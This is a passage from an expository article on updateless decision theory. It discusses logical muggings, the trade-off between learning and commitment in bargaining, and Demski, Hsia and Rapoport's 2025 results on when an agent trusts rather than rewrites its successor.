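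Some academic decision theorists would question whether an agent that refuses to pay Omega is inconsistent. Under an approach called sophisticated choice, an agent predicts what it will do later and plans around that. It knows it will refuse once it has seen the digit, so it never makes a plan to pay that it would later abandon. Dai accepted this but pointed out that, given the chance beforehand, the agent would change itself into one that pays. Its plans are therefore consistent over time, but it fails Yudkowsky's test of reflective consistency.

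### The value of learning and the value of commitment

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on versions of UDT that handle uncertainty about mathematics, argues that all these rules face the same trade-off. Knowing a digit of pi may help an agent in situations it can't foresee. But if the agent lets its actions depend on the digit, what it does when the digit is even may work against its interests in the case where the digit is odd. The agent faces this conflict with every mathematical fact, so it has to decide repeatedly which facts its actions should depend on.

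This trade-off can be harder than it is in the two-bets case, where the agent knows about both bets in advance and can choose a policy that uses the digit with the bookmaker and disregards it with Omega. Soto makes a similar point about someone who expects to need a digit only if a quiz-show host asks for it. That person could commit to calculating the digit for the host and then forgetting it. The difficulty comes from uses the agent hasn't thought of, because it has to decide how to treat the information before it knows what the information is good for.

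Soto thinks logical muggings will be rare but that bargaining often has the same structure. In a commitment race such as a game of chicken, a driver who learns what the other will do avoids a crash but can be exploited. A driver who commits first may crash if the other has also committed early.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If the agent's procedure for deciding depends on what it has learned, others can exploit that dependence. If it doesn't, the agent has fixed its response in advance, which makes it updateless.

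Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because learning something doesn't make it lose coordination with its counterfactual selves. Soto agreed, and said his description of updateless agents as afraid to learn was partly a caricature. His concern is that the agent must judge in advance how far its actions should depend on what it will learn, and that no rule for this works regardless of what the agent believes. Agents with different starting beliefs will judge this differently and may end up in conflict.

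Another commenter suggested that an agent could treat its own reluctance to learn something true as a warning that its future self would mishandle the information, and correct that part of its policy now. Soto answered that the correction also relies on a judgment the agent makes in advance, which can be wrong.

Greater intelligence might help with that judgment, but Soto doubts it would be enough. Becoming more capable makes it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of oneself, and Soto thinks bargaining between very capable AI systems is more like playing a copy. He considers it less likely than not that most of these systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and easily avoid commitment races.

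### When an agent trusts its successors

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, approach the problem through an agent's view of its later self. In their definition, an earlier agent trusts a later one if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify the later one. A property of the agent "tiles" if each version trusts the next to keep it. Earlier work on tiling concerned agents that had to prove their successors would act well, which Löb's theorem made difficult. Demski and colleagues instead consider agents that reason with probabilities.

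Their first result is for a version of UDT that chooses a complete policy at the start. They assume that the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behavior, so a policy that has the agent rewrite itself is worth the same as one that produces identical behavior without the rewriting. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof is short but reveals little about trust, because the agent makes only one decision and has no later self to rely on. A real agent also can't choose its response to every possible observation in one enormous calculation. They want an agent to trust a successor even when it can't predict what the successor will do.

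They therefore return to Dai's original version, which chooses one response at a time. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory in between and tells it which round it is in. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red in the other round, pressing red has the higher expected payoff. It may then end up with $5 instead of $10, so it would have a good reason to rewrite itself beforehand.

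The main theorem excludes such cases by assumption. It also assumes that one act of self-modification can force only one response at some other point, and that a forced response has the same payoff as one made freely. The agent knows that its later self will follow the same decision rule, but not what it will choose. A forced choice can't be worth more than the best choice available at that point. Since the agent expects its later self to do equally well without being forced, it gains nothing by forcing the choice.

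The paper acknowledges that this expectation is a strong assumption. The agent must value "whatever my later self judges best" at least as highly as the best available choice. This is like a chess player knowing how good her next move will be before she knows what it is. An agent with limited computing power often won't know this, and the theorem is least realistic when the agent's uncertainty is about mathematics.

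Demski and colleagues say that a logical inductor's starting beliefs are "terrible", because it hasn't yet had time to make them coherent. They want an agent to disregard what it has learned only when it has a reason to. They illustrate this with another mugging. Omega has a biased coin, and every possible bias is equally likely. It lets the agent watch some practice tosses, then tosses the coin again. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads.

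If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them as evidence and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice tosses, that probability is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. If Omega instead averages over every sequence of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the actual ones and pay. The agent follows UDT in both versions, and it uses the evidence only when Omega's prediction is conditional on it.

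An agent that treated mathematical results the same way could correct most of its early errors and still pay Omega in the logical mugging. In 2023, Demski and Soto tried to build a version of UDT for such results, but Demski and colleagues say it was not very good and led to no theorem about trust. The 2025 paper contains only a conjecture that further constraints on the inductor would make such a theorem possible.

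One obstacle is deciding what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. The paper proposes using the agent's entire state of belief. But at any time a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be longer than any statement it has assigned a probability to. Unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat adds rules for such long statements, so that each change in the inductor's beliefs again looks like ordinary conditioning. The agent would still need reliable beliefs about what would follow if its policy assigned a certain action to one of these enormous belief states. The paper expects that, even if all this works, the resulting theorems will still be "woefully unrealistic".
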